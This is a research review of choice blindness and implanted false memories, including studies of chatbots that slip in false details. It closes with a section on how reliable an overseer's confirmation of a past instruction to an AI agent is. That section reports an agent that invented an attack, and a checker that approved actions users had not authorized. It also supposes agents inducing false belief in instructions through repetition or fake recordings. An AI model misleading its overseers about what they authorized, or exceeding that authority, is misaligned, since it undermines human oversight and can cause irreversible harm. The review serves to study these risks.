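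The answer scales were printed on removable stickers. While participants filled out the second sheet, an experimenter peeled the sticker off the first, uncovered a blank scale and filled it in with one answer changed. An experimenter used the same method on the second sheet while participants talked with another experimenter. In total, the experimenters moved three answers per person by an average of 56 mm. Each move changed the answer's meaning, for example from "disagree" to "agree" or "uncertain".

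An experimenter then went through ten of the statements with each participant, said aloud what they had supposedly answered, and asked them to describe and justify what they had seen. Participants accepted 39% of the alterations and corrected the rest. Seventy-two percent of participants accepted at least one.

Only eight people suspected that anyone had tampered with their answers. Three said so during the discussion, and five did when the experimenters asked at the end whether anything had seemed strange. The others who corrected an answer thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the line, and one apologized for being "sloppy".

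Participants made about 98 corrections in total. The eight suspicious people each had three altered answers, so they made at most 24 of those corrections. People who suspected nothing therefore made at least about 74, or three quarters.

Participants could correct an altered answer just by comparing it with their memory of the film. To suspect tampering, they had to compare it with their memory of filling in the form, or trust their memory of the film enough to conclude that they could never have given that answer. Most participants thought they had made a mistake. That is usually reasonable, because people misread questions and few expect a researcher to swap their answers with hidden stickers.

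A participant who apologizes for a mistake they never made has still accepted the altered answer as their own, so by that standard false acceptance was far more common than 39%. The corrections were also inexact. Only 17% of the new marks matched the original ones, and 64% lay on the same side of the original mark as the alteration, which Stille and colleagues describe as moving towards it. However, the average difference was only 8 mm, and a mark near the end of the line had little room to move the other way.

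An "are you sure?" message from an AI agent could produce the same kind of correction. A user who answers "no, don't delete those" might stop a mistake but leave a log that wrongly shows them changing their mind.

### What happens to later answers

Misleading information can change how people remember an event, which psychologists call the misinformation effect. Someone who sees a car drive past a stop sign and later hears about a yield sign may come to remember a yield sign. According to the discrepancy detection principle, proposed in 1986, misinformation is more likely to change a person's memory if they don't notice that it conflicts with what they remember. People who accept an altered record, by definition, did not notice the conflict.

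Memory blindness combines the two effects. It means failing to notice that one's own memory report was altered, and then remembering the event as the altered report has it. Stille and colleagues tested for it with a second questionnaire immediately after the discussion, which asked questions such as "Does the older man wear glasses?" Where participants had accepted an alteration, their later answer had moved towards it in 68% of cases. Only 19% of their unaltered answers changed at all. (These figures leave out two of the six statements that the experimenters altered, because participants could interpret them in several ways.)

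This is a large difference, but some of it may have other causes. People probably accepted alterations mainly where their memory was weak, and those answers might have changed more often anyway. A participant who had spent several minutes explaining why the man wore no glasses might also have wanted to stay consistent. Stille's team tried to reduce this pressure by changing the answer format and asking participants to describe what they remembered from the film. But without a delay, the experiment can't show whether the memory had changed or only the answer.

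Kevin Cochran and colleagues, who introduced the term "memory blindness", published two experiments in 2016. Cochran's thesis describes what appears to be the first. Students watched slides of a thief stealing a woman's wallet, then answered ten questions about details such as the thief's height, on 15-point scales. Later, the experimenters showed them their answers, with three moved by four points. To make sure the students read the false answers, the experimenters asked follow-up questions, such as what brand the thief's jacket was.

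When the students answered the original questions again, their answers to the altered items moved about one point towards the false answers on average. Answers to the other items showed no overall shift. Of their answers to the altered items, 39% stayed exactly the same, compared with 59% for the unaltered items, so the students weren't simply copying the false record. Some may have compromised between what they remembered and what they had supposedly said.

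Cochran also told half of the students that the answers they were shown came from another participant. Compared with students who thought the answers were their own, these students shifted their answers about as much on one measure and more on another. This is evidence against Stille and colleagues' suggestion that misinformation may be especially powerful when people believe it came from themselves. Some students may have been more likely to notice the conflict when they thought the answer was their own.

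In the second experiment, people watched slides of a man stealing a car radio and then tried to pick him out of six photographs. Scientific American's *Do You Suffer from Memory Blindness?* reports 379 participants. The experimenters showed some of them a different face from the lineup, as if they had picked it, and asked them to explain the choice. Almost half of them noticed the switch, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Mistaking a murderer*.

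Everyone later saw the same lineup again. Among the people who had missed the swap, 54% picked someone new, compared with 13% of those who had noticed it. This fits the discrepancy detection principle, but people who remembered the thief poorly may have been more likely both to miss the swap and to change their minds.

Stille and colleagues report that, of the people who missed the swap and then changed their choice, 57% switched to the false face. That is about 31% of everyone who missed the swap (0.54 × 0.57). Scientific American's article gives this figure as 53.7%, but that appears to include people who switched to any face. The false face still had a clear influence, because it would have attracted only about 20% of the changes if people had chosen at random among the other five faces.

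A few experiments suggest that accepting an altered record can have effects that last for days or longer:

- In an experiment by Merckelbach and colleagues, participants rated how often they had various psychological symptoms. The experimenters raised two of the ratings and asked about them, and 63% of participants accepted both. A week later, these participants still rated the two symptoms higher than the others.
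- Henkel and Mather had people choose between options such as two cars, and a week later falsely "reminded" some of them which one they had picked. They remembered more good features for the option they were told they had chosen, including features that neither option had originally had.

These effects don't always occur. In two of the lineup experiments by Sagana and colleagues, participants identified people from the same lineups again 24 hours after the experimenters had swapped some of their choices. Only two participants changed their answer, and neither chose the face that the experimenters had swapped in.

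People can also come to accept that they said something they don't remember saying, as one murder suspect seems to have done. Cochran and colleagues describe a suspect in the murder of Martha Moxley whose ex-wife, working with an investigator, falsely told him that he had confessed to her during a car trip years earlier. He denied it at first. Several months later, during a polygraph test, he agreed that he had confessed. He repeated this in court but said he had no memory of it. He was under unusual pressure, and one case can't show how common this is.

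### Swapped choices between AI responses

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports the experiment in this group that is closest to everyday work with AI. Developers often train language models on people's judgments about which of two responses is better, and Wu tested whether people would notice if someone reversed their judgments. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After ten of these choices, a new page showed one response under a heading that said they had chosen it as the better one, and asked them to explain why. On four of those ten pages, the response shown was the one they had rejected.

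Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people noticed none. One participant had preferred a response that mentioned the planet Venus when explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page instead showed one that called Lucifer itself a planet. The participant praised its "specific and accurate information" and repeated its claim about how bright Lucifer is in the sky.

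Most of the explanations were less striking. Wu had language models compare each one with both responses, then checked their classifications by hand.

| What the explanation referred to | Number | Share of swaps |
|---|---|---|
| The response the participant had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| Neither in particular ("Good response. I like it") | 71 | 35.5% |
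| The swap itself | 18 | 9% |

Participants clearly confabulated in about a fifth of cases, praising features of the response they had rejected. More often, they explained their original choice while looking at the other response. One wrote that "it" gave more detail about what Columbus wanted to do, although only their original choice did.

Wu describes these 69 explanations as evidence of implicit detection, meaning that participants registered the swap in some way but couldn't report it. A simpler interpretation is that they remembered their choice correctly, answered from memory, and missed the swap because they barely looked at the text on the page. They had read both responses moments earlier and had no reason to reread the one they chose.

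The task partly explains the high rate of unnoticed swaps. The responses were unfamiliar, the choice had no consequences, and participants often had little reason to prefer one response over the other. Their choices matched the preferences already recorded for the same pairs only 56% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The page also showed only one response, so they couldn't compare the two again. People would probably notice more often if someone reversed an instruction they cared about.

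### Why people notice more in some experiments than in others

The lowest rates of choice blindness come from experiments on eyewitnesses and on people's own misconduct. In *Yes, I have sometimes stolen bikes* (2013), 67 people answered 18 questions about things like shoplifting, and the experimenters secretly altered two of each person's answers. People missed 15% of these changes when questioned and still accepted about 10% after the interview. In the lineup experiments by Sagana and colleagues, some groups missed hardly any swaps by the end.

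These low figures need careful interpretation because they include swaps that people reported only afterwards as noticed. Sagana's team described an imaginary experiment with swapped choices, asked participants whether they thought the same had happened to them, and counted anyone who said yes as having noticed. In two of the three experiments with almost no unnoticed swaps, catching just one of several swaps was also enough to count as noticing. About a third of participants in all three experiments had raised no objection at the time of the swap.

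Two other experiments used people's own written accounts. In *Witnesses' failure to detect covert manipulations in their written statements* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2017), participants typed a description of a filmed assault. The experimenters changed up to four details, gave participants a printed copy to read and interviewed them about it. In *Deceiving suspects about the content of their alibis* (Sauerland, Mehlkopf and colleagues, 2016), 90 people walked around a university building for 15 minutes, and some of them stole an envelope during the walk. They all then wrote an alibi. Several days later, an experimenter read each person six sentences from their alibi, three of them altered, and asked questions about them.

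| Experiment | Altered record | Delay | Missed at the time | Still missed when asked afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Choice between two faces | Seconds | 87% | 74% |
| Wu | Choice between AI responses | About a second | 91% | – |
| Stille and colleagues | Answers about a film | Minutes | 39% (left uncorrected) | – |
| *Yes, I have sometimes stolen bikes* | Answers about misconduct | Minutes | 15% | 10% |
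| The same | The same | 1 week | 36% | 4% |
| Sagana and colleagues, lineups | Face picked from a lineup | Under a second | 32–35% | 0–6% |
| The same | The same | 48 hours | 68% | 39% |
| Sagana and colleagues, statements | Written account of a film | Under 30 minutes | 26% | 11% |
| The same | The same | 48 hours | 25% | 12% |
| The same | The same | 1 month | 63% | 46% |
| Sauerland and colleagues | Written alibi | 2–5 days | 91% | 69% |

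Some of this variation comes from how researchers counted detections. Wu counted participants as noticing a change only if they said explicitly that they had not chosen the displayed response. In the experiment with written statements, saying that a woman supposedly of normal weight was "a bit overweight" was enough to count as noticing. Stille's team reported corrections separately from suspicion. By a standard like Wu's, nearly all of the team's participants would have missed the alterations at the time, because only three said that the answers weren't theirs. Participants in the two studies may therefore have behaved much more similarly than the 39% and 91% figures suggest.

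A longer delay seems to make alterations harder to notice. People missed about twice as many swapped faces after 48 hours as they did immediately. They noticed altered written statements about as often after two days, but much less often after a month. This fits the source monitoring framework, since memories lose detail over time. But choice blindness doesn't require a long delay, since Johansson's and Wu's participants missed swaps only seconds after choosing.

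In some experiments, larger changes are easier to notice. The answers that Stille's participants corrected had moved by an average of 60 mm, compared with 49 mm for those they accepted. Hall and colleagues found no such relationship in a later study of political attitudes, possibly because their alterations covered a smaller range. The subject of a change may matter more than its size. In the written statements, people tested after a month still noticed 72% of the changes to whether the attacker pushed the victim to the ground, but only 10% of the changes to how two bystanders left with their bicycles. In the alibi experiment, participants noticed only one of the 20 changes to when things happened or how long they took.

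People are probably more likely to reject an altered answer when it concerns something important, since few would let a record say that they had shoplifted if they never had. But importance doesn't reliably protect them. Hall's participants accepted reversals of their views on contested political issues, and Stille's accepted changes to central details of a kidnapping. How definite someone's original knowledge was may matter more. A person who has never stolen a bike can reject an answer saying they have, even if they don't remember the questionnaire.

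Stille and colleagues suggest that people become suspicious when a record leaves their sight. The forms in their own study stayed in view, whereas the experimenters in the misconduct study took the completed questionnaires out of the room for ten minutes. The explanation is plausible, but it would apply only to people who consider that a record might be false, and the other experiments offer little support for it. The alibis were out of sight for days, yet people objected to only 9% of the alterations.

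Another, possibly more important, difference is that participants in the alibi experiment listened to the record, while those in the experiment with written statements read it. Sagana and colleagues cite an earlier study by Christianson and colleagues that compared the two directly. Participants who knew they were supposed to look for errors in their statements found 72% of the changes when they read the text aloud, but only 15% when the experimenter read it to them.

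The same thing can happen outside the laboratory. In the case of Bernard Maughan, which Sagana and colleagues describe in their lineup paper, an eyewitness said he thought it was number six. The official wrote down number seven, who was the suspect, and read the sentence back. Neither the witness nor the solicitor present objected. The defendant's solicitor discovered the mistake two years later, while reviewing the tapes for an appeal.

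### Whether people really fail to notice

Some participants may notice an alteration and say nothing, to be polite or to avoid looking inconsistent. In the alibi experiment, participants who had stolen the envelope objected to only one of 87 alterations during the interview. When the experimenters told them afterwards that some people's statements had been altered, they identified about 26% of the alterations, which was not reliably different from the rate for innocent participants. Sauerland and colleagues think these participants may have kept quiet during the interview to avoid suspicion.

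But politeness can't explain most of the results. Wu's participants and Cochran's students took part online, with no experimenter present to offend. All but three of Stille's participants were willing to correct at least one answer in the record. But blaming oneself is a polite way to correct someone else's mistake. Before asking participants what they had noticed, Stille's team never told them directly that someone might have altered their answers, so more than eight people may have had doubts.

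Another objection is that participants weren't paying attention. This is a serious concern about Wu's experiment, where more than a third of the explanations were so vague that they could have applied to almost any response. It applies less to Stille's, where people discussed each statement face to face. Cochran included questions to check whether students were reading carefully, and the results were similar with and without the 15 students who failed at least one.

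Inattention would still be a reason to doubt how deeply people had accepted the false record, since someone who skims a page and writes "Good response" has hardly come to believe anything new. But people also tend to skim records of their past choices outside experiments, so they could easily miss alterations there too.

A third possibility is that people notice the change at some level but don't report it. Wu cites a 2025 experiment in which measurements of participants' pupils suggested that some had detected swaps they never mentioned. In Wu's own experiment, 11 people objected to at least one swap, and another nine didn't object at the time but described the swapping in a questionnaire at the end. Some of these nine may have vaguely felt that something was wrong and only recognized it when a question prompted them to think about it. Others may have been guessing with hindsight.

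If people notice that an answer was swapped but don't say so, that would change what we can infer about the mind from choice blindness, but the recorded answers would still be wrong. Wu points out that a company collecting people's preferences sees only their answers, so an annotator who silently notices a swap has the same effect on the data as one who doesn't.

The alibi experiment also shows how readily people accept records of their own statements. Participants heard 270 altered sentences and 270 genuine ones. When the experimenters asked afterwards, participants accepted 69% of the altered sentences and wrongly rejected only nine of the genuine ones, or about 3%. In signal detection terms, they could tell the difference to some extent (d′ ≈ 1.3) but were strongly biased towards accepting sentences as their own (c ≈ −1.2), even after the experimenters had told them that alterations were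 possible. This bias causes few errors in everyday life, where most records of what people said are roughly accurate.

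## How fake photos, videos and conversations create false memories of one's own past

A fake photo, video or remark can convince people that something happened when it didn't, and a minority of them go on to "remember" it. Unlike the experiments that altered answers people had given, the ones described here used wholly invented events, such as a childhood balloon ride, or false details about something people had just seen. None of these experiments used a voice clone or a made-up instruction to an AI agent, so they apply to those cases only by analogy.

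### From a suggestion to a memory

The psychologist Ira Hyman and his colleagues described three steps by which false childhood memories form. The person first accepts that the event could have happened. They then imagine it, filling in who was there and what it looked like. Finally, they mistake what they imagined for a memory, which is a failure of source monitoring.

Much of the evidence comes from memory implantation experiments. A researcher tells an adult about several events from their childhood, one of which never happened, and says that a relative reported them all. The researcher then asks what the person remembers about each event.

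People are much more likely to form false memories of plausible events. In a small experiment by Kathy Pezdek and colleagues, listed in the review *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, three of 20 participants formed some false memory of getting lost in a shopping mall, but none formed a false memory of receiving an enema. Imagining an event also makes a false memory more likely. Hyman and a colleague falsely told 65 students that they had once spilled a punch bowl at a wedding. Some recollection of the spill was reported by 36% of those asked to imagine it and 12% of those asked only to think about it.

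The last step, accepting the false event as a memory, is harder to observe. Nash, Wade and Brewer, in *Why do Doctored Images Distort Memory?*, suggest three ways a fake picture could contribute to it. The picture may make the event feel familiar, supply details that make it easier to imagine, or be such convincing evidence that people accept even a vague mental image as a memory.

People can also come to believe that something happened without remembering it. Most adults believe they once learned to walk, but nobody expects them to remember it. Researchers therefore often measure belief and memory separately. Nash and his co-authors asked participants to rate from 1 to 8 how sure they were that they had done something, and then how clearly they remembered doing it. When an AI agent asks a user to confirm a past instruction, the user could wrongly confirm it because they believe they gave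 it, even if they don't remember doing so.

### The balloon ride

In 2002, Kimberley Wade and three colleagues published the first experiment to use doctored photographs to try to create false childhood memories. The participants were 20 students in New Zealand, aged 18 to 28. A relative of each student secretly provided childhood photos and confirmed that the student had never been in a hot air balloon. The researchers then pasted the student, as a child, and at least one family member into a picture of a balloon.

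Each student discussed this picture and three genuine ones in three interviews over one to two weeks. If they couldn't remember an event, the interviewer assured them this was common and had them close their eyes and picture the scene. The students also took copies of the photos home and spent a few minutes each night trying to remember the events.

None of the 20 participants remembered the balloon ride when they first saw the picture, but by the last interview ten had described some memory of it. One of the ten had first said they had no memory whatsoever of being in a balloon. In the last interview, this student said the ride was at a local school and cost about $10, and was fairly sure that their mother had taken the photo from the ground.

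The Association for Psychological Science's *Photoshop Your Past* says that half of the participants "remembered" the ride, which makes the result sound stronger than it was. Of those ten people, only four had what the researchers called a clear false memory, meaning that they claimed to remember the ride and added consistent details that weren't in the picture. The other six had partial false memories. They elaborated on the picture, for example by describing their feelings or who else was present, but didn't say that they remembered the ride. On average, they were 25% confident that it had happened, compared with 67% for people with clear false memories. For the real events that participants recalled, average confidence was 91%.

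Participants seem to have treated the photo more as proof that the ride happened than as a source of details. Fewer than 30% of their statements about the ride described anything visible in the photo, and several participants reasoned that the ride must have happened because there was a photo of it.

This experiment had no group that imagined the ride without seeing a picture, so it can't show how much the picture contributed. A later balloon experiment, reported in *Anchoring effects in the development of false childhood memories* by Wade, Garry and colleagues, suggests that the imagination exercises were important. In it, 53 people received both a doctored photo and a written description, a few days apart. In the first interview, none reported anything false until the interviewer had guided them through imagining the ride.

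### How common these false memories are

Wade, Garry and their co-authors cite 13 studies that tried to implant false memories. On average, 37% of participants reported images or memories of the false event, but the results of individual studies ranged from 0% to 81%. In the best-known experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell told 24 adults that they had once been lost in a mall, and found a rate of 25%. Gillian Murphy and colleagues recently repeated the experiment with a larger sample and found a rate of 35%.

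Much of the dispute is about what should count as a false memory. The table gives results from three papers by Hyman and his colleagues and from the first balloon experiment, which used similar criteria.

| Suggested event | Participants | Any false recollection | Full or clear false memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three childhood mishaps | 51 | 26% | 12% |
| Spilled punch bowl, thinking about it | 65 in both groups | 12% | 9% |
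| Spilled punch bowl, imagining it | 65 in both groups | 36% | 25% |
| Spilled punch bowl, later experiment | 66 | 27% | 15% |
| Balloon ride | 20 | 50% | 20% |

In most of these experiments, counting only full memories cuts the false-memory rate by about half. Even then, trained raters decide who has a false memory by reading what participants said, and the participants may be less sure. In the later punch bowl experiment, people the raters judged to have a clear false memory rated their confidence in it at 2.6 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.4 for people who recalled nothing. Critics can reasonably say that many of the people judged to have false memories were describing a scene they had been asked to picture and were not convinced it was real.

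Alan Scoboria and colleagues tried to settle the matter by applying one set of criteria to data from eight studies, with 423 participants. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports that in that analysis about 30% of participants had formed a false memory, and another 23% accepted to some degree that the event had happened. This supports the critics in that most participants did not form a false memory, even after repeated interviews, but more than half accepted the event at least to some extent.

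For comparison, Hyman's participants recalled around 90% of the real events their parents had reported, according to the review *Current state of 'lost in the mall'*. People are thus much less likely to "remember" a false event than a real one, although you can't tell from an individual report whether the event happened.

### Video of something the person didn't do

People expect to have forgotten much of their childhood. In *Innocent But Proven Guilty*, Nash and Wade (2008) tested whether fake evidence would also mislead people about something that had happened only two or three hours earlier.

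Thirty students at the University of Warwick answered quiz questions on a computer and bet fake money on their answers. When they saw a green tick for a right answer, they were supposed to take money from the "bank", and when they saw a red cross for a wrong one, they were supposed to return money. A camera filmed them. While a student was away, the experimenters edited a clip of them correctly collecting their winnings, replacing the tick on the screen with a cross so that the student seemed to be taking money they owed.

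When the students returned, the experimenter accused them of once taking money from the bank when they should have returned it. All of them heard that video evidence existed, but only half saw the clip. The experimenter then asked them to sign a confession that would cost them their £6 payment. A second experiment, with 30 other students, raised the number of supposed offences to three, an accusation that outside volunteers considered much less plausible.

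Almost everybody signed. To find out whether they also believed the accusation, the researchers had a colleague pose as another participant in the waiting room, ask them what had happened and secretly record the conversation.

| Accusation | Evidence | Signed at once | Fully believed it | Fully or partly believed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took money once | Told about a video | 73% | 60% | 67% |
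| Took money once | Saw the video | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Took money three times | Told about a video | 80% | 13% | 60% |
| Took money three times | Saw the video | 93% | 73% | 87% |

The fake video persuaded people but seldom gave them a memory of taking the money. Only three of the 60 students described, as if they knew, how they had come to take it. When asked in the waiting room whether they remembered doing it, one student said no, but added that the video was "kind of quite clear". This student believed the accusation because of the evidence.

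Each percentage comes from only 15 people. In the second experiment, the researchers also replaced four students who became suspicious, which probably raised the rates a little. Since every student heard that a video existed, we don't know how many would have believed an accusation made without any evidence. Nash and Wade point out that the task itself may have made people unsure of what they had done. In the first experiment, students got an average of ten of the 15 questions wrong, so they had many chances to slip up.

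A related experiment did include a group that received no evidence. Sixty people did a similar gambling task, each sitting next to someone who secretly worked for the researchers. The researchers later accused this neighbour of cheating and asked participants to sign a witness statement, but only if they had seen it happen. According to Medical Xpress' *Fake video dramatically alters eyewitness accounts* (2009), nearly 40% of those who watched a doctored video signed immediately, and another 10% did so when asked again. Only 10% signed after merely hearing that a video existed, and about 5% after hearing only the accusation. (The abstract of the study, *Can fabricated evidence induce false eyewitness testimony?* by Wade, Green and Nash (2010), puts the difference at three times, which is less than these percentages suggest.)

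Some of the people who signed may have known that they hadn't seen any cheating but trusted the video and wanted to help. So their signatures don't show that they believed the video over what they had seen themselves, although the University of Warwick described them that way.

### Seeing oneself in the picture

In *Why do Doctored Images Distort Memory?*, 60 people sat opposite a research assistant and copied 26 simple actions. Two days later, they watched clips of 12 actions, including two that no one had performed in the session. For those two, one group saw doctored clips of themselves watching the assistant do the actions. Another group saw the assistant doing them alone, and a third saw a stranger doing them in a different room. The experimenter didn't say where any of the clips came from.

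Participants in all three groups, even those who had seen a stranger, became more inclined to believe that they had performed the two actions and to report remembering them. This fits the idea that pictures make an event feel familiar. But the effect was much larger, by more than 1.2 standard deviations, in people who had seen themselves. Seeing the assistant in the right room had no more effect than seeing the stranger, so matching details alone didn't seem to help. Nash and colleagues conclude that clips of oneself work mainly because they are credible evidence.

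They acknowledge that clips with more familiar details may also make an action feel more familiar. Participants were slightly more confident that they had performed the real actions when the clips showed more of the original scene.

The false memories were also easier to undo than one would expect from the ratings. When the experimenters explained the trick and asked which two actions were false, 60% of participants named both correctly. Many had evidently kept enough of their real memories to identify the false actions once they had a reason to try. Participants who had seen themselves in the clips identified an average of 1.4 of the two false actions, and the other groups 1.65, but this difference was not statistically reliable.

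### Pictures and videos edited with AI

These experimenters had to doctor each clip by hand, but Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) used commercial AI tools in *Synthetic Human Memories*. Their 200 participants looked at 24 pictures, including news photos and holiday snapshots, for two minutes, played Pac-Man for two more, and then saw the set again in one of four versions. In the edited sets, AI had changed half of the pictures, for example by removing a bride's smile or adding a military vehicle. A video generator turned each picture in some of the sets into a five-second clip.

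Participants then answered questions about the original pictures. The table shows the results for the 12 pictures that had edited versions.

| What participants saw the second time | Wrong answers | Unsure or right |
|---|---|---|
| The original pictures | 18.9% | 81.1% |
| AI videos made from the originals | 23.7% | 76.3% |
| AI-edited pictures | 31.4% | 68.6% |
| AI videos made from the edited pictures | 38.7% | 61.3% |

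The edited pictures raised the error rate by about 0.8 standard deviations compared with the originals, and the videos made from them by about 1.2. These are large effects, but the strongest version produced only 2.4 more wrong answers out of 12. The additional increase from turning the edited pictures into videos was not clearly reliable. People who had seen these videos were also more confident in their wrong answers, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.5 for people who had seen the originals twice.

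The researchers call every wrong answer a false memory, a much looser standard than in the balloon experiments. By this standard, even people who saw only genuine pictures had false memories 19% of the time. Participants had seen two versions of the same picture within minutes and had to say which version a detail came from. Many may have mixed up the versions or guessed. The pictures also showed strangers, so the errors were not about participants' own lives.

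All of the second sets carried a label saying the pictures were enhanced, and people still made mistakes. Pataranutaporn and colleagues infer that such labels may not be enough. That is probably right, but no group saw the pictures without a label, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the label reduced the errors.

### Chatbots that slip in false details

A question can also introduce a false detail. Chan and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Most of them then answered 25 questions, five of which contained something false. One asked whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot.

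One group answered the questions in an online form, and another answered a chatbot that followed a fixed script. A third group talked to a language-model chatbot instructed to agree with their answers and reinforce them. If someone said yes to the question about the camera, this chatbot confirmed the answer, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praised the person's attention to detail. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone answered questions about the video immediately afterwards and again a week later.

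| Group | False memories immediately | After one week |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

People questioned by the language-model chatbot accepted an average of 1.8 of the five false details, or 36.4%, which the paper wrongly describes as the share of users who were misled. That average was about 0.7 standard deviations higher than with the online form. The scripted chatbot didn't reliably mislead people more than the form did, so just being questioned by a chatbot seems to matter little.

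The language-model chatbot's effect may have come more from its praise and added detail than from AI. A scripted program that always replied "Your answer is correct" might have had much of the same effect, but the experiment didn't test one. Chan and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which a social robot misled people about as much as a human did. The result is still relevant to everyday assistants, because a chatbot that agrees too readily could strengthen a user's mistakes without anyone intending it.

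The false details persisted over the week. The gap between the language-model chatbot group and the control group shrank from 26 percentage points to 16 because the control group made more mistakes.

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) compared misleading conversations with misleading texts. The 180 participants read an article, such as one about shoplifting in Britain, and then read an AI summary of it, discussed it with a chatbot, or did neither. Some of the summaries and chatbots mixed false claims with accurate ones. People who talked to a misleading chatbot made the most errors about what the article said.

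The abstract reports that misleading summaries also increased false memories, but *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that this increase was small enough to be due to chance. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The misleading chatbot also left people less confident in their memories overall, whereas the interviews by Chan's team had made people more confident in the false ones. This difference may have arisen because the interviewing chatbot kept telling people they were right.

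A conversation also gives an AI more chances to repeat itself. Repetition makes written and spoken information more credible, as Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026) note in *Registered report*, which extends this research to AI-generated images. An agent could therefore make a supposed instruction seem more genuine with each progress report that mentions it.

### Whether a realistic picture or voice adds anything

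In 2005, Maryanne Garry and Kimberley Wade gave people either a doctored photo or a written description of the balloon ride, and the description produced more false images and memories. They suggested that a description lets people imagine the event in ways that fit their own lives, whereas a photo fixes many of the details.

The later experiment with 53 people only partly supports this. Those who read the description first reported more false images and memories by the end than those who saw the photo first (p = 0.04). But in the first interview, when each person had seen only one or the other, descriptions did not produce more false reports than photos. The pooled data from Scoboria's team are consistent with Garry and Wade's experiment, since the rate of false memories rose to 46% in studies that used personal details and imagination exercises but no photo of the event.

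Murphy and colleagues made a similar comparison with deepfakes, videos in which AI has replaced one person's face with another's. They showed people clips from film remakes that had never been made. About half of the nearly 440 participants falsely remembered the remakes, according to Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories*. However, plain text descriptions of the remakes were just as effective at creating false memories.

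These results seem to conflict with the doctored-video experiments, where seeing the evidence had a clear effect. The results probably differ because the experiments made different comparisons. Garry, Wade and Murphy's team compared a picture or video with a description used in its place. In the gambling experiments, everyone heard the accusation, and some people also saw the video. A picture may therefore be no more convincing than a good description, but still make a claim more convincing when added to it. Even a genuine photo can do this. In another implantation experiment, slightly under half of participants remembered putting slime in a teacher's desk after reading about it, but over 70% did if they also saw a real photo of their school class.

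A voice clone would probably work the same way, as extra evidence for a claim that an agent also makes in words. The experiment with clips of simple actions suggests that evidence is especially persuasive when it shows the person themselves. But people know their own faces from mirrors and photos, while many find recordings of their voice strange, so a cloned clip might be less convincing than a doctored video. No experiment described here tests this.

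A fake video may add more when the claim is harder to believe. When Nash and Wade accused students of a single mistake, 60% of those who were only told about a video fully believed the accusation, almost as many as the 67% who watched it. With three mistakes, the figures were 13% and 73%. The pattern is tentative, because the groups were tiny and it largely disappears if partial belief is also counted. If the pattern holds, an agent wouldn't need a voice clone to convince a user that they had asked for something routine, such as another run of the tests. A fake recording would matter more for an instruction the user would otherwise doubt having given.

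## What a person's confirmation of past instructions to an AI agent is worth

A confirmation request asks an overseer, the person who instructs an AI agent and is responsible for checking what it does, whether they gave a particular instruction earlier. For example, an agent might write, "On November 14 you asked me to delete the staging backups once the migration finished. Is that right?" In some realistic conditions, a "yes" is almost no evidence that the overseer gave the instruction. Any estimate of how strong this evidence is has to combine reports about real agents with results from other settings.

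### What the overseer is answering

The value of a confirmation depends largely on who kept the record. If software stored the overseer's message as it arrived, the agent can look the instruction up and hardly needs to ask. An agent that relies on its own notes, or on a summary of a long conversation, needs the overseer to check its account of what happened, because it can't find errors in that record by rereading it.

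The agent usually chooses the wording too. The request about the backups combines several claims: that there was an instruction, that it came on November 14, that it was to delete the backups rather than archive them, and that it depended on the migration. An overseer who remembers saying something about the backups may well say "yes" to all of them.

A question can also lead people to accept that something happened when it didn't. In *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up*, the developer therealjhuber describes an agent that reported an attempted attack and asked how to proceed. The developer chose to investigate the attack first, and only then thought to ask whether it was real. The agent searched the files and replied that it had made the attack up.

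The value of a confirmation also depends on how much the overseer can see. An overseer who sees the surrounding messages might remember what they were doing that day, but one who sees only a single sentence will probably ask themselves whether it sounds like something they would have said. That question helps them catch a false instruction if it is strange. But someone who has been planning a migration for weeks will find it natural that they asked for the old backups to be deleted.

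Overseers are much better placed to say whether they want something now than whether they asked for it earlier. If an agent asks "Did you ask for this?" and treats a "yes" as permission to delete the backups, it is acting on a memory that may be wrong. Even a direct "yes, go ahead" can depend on that memory, because people who think they already made a decision may assume they had good reasons for it.

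An agent can also read too much into an accurate confirmation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic checker that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorized, the checker let 17% through. In most of the misses the company examined, the checker had flagged the danger but wrongly treated something the user really said as permission. One user could truthfully have confirmed asking the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, but that request didn't authorize it to overwrite the project's history.

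### How false instructions get into the record

Some false records come from ordinary software faults or bad summaries. For example, Anthropic reports in a release note that Claude Code had been treating messages from scheduled tasks and other programs as if the user had typed them. After the fix, such messages can no longer approve a pending action. Anthropic also meant to clear an agent's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. This left the agent with less of its earlier reasoning to consult if someone asked why it had done something, though it didn't invent any instructions.

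Summaries can be inaccurate even without a bug. An agent might record "We could delete the backups at some point" in its notes as "user wants backups deleted", and the overseer would have to notice this fairly subtle difference weeks later.

An agent can also mistake its own text for the user's, as in the case of Dwyer's typos. Since about June 2025, Dwyer had let coding agents work without asking permission for each action, and he had been watching them less closely since December. He first noticed the confusion on January 27, 2026, and suspected it was related to how Claude Code hands parts of a job to other agents.

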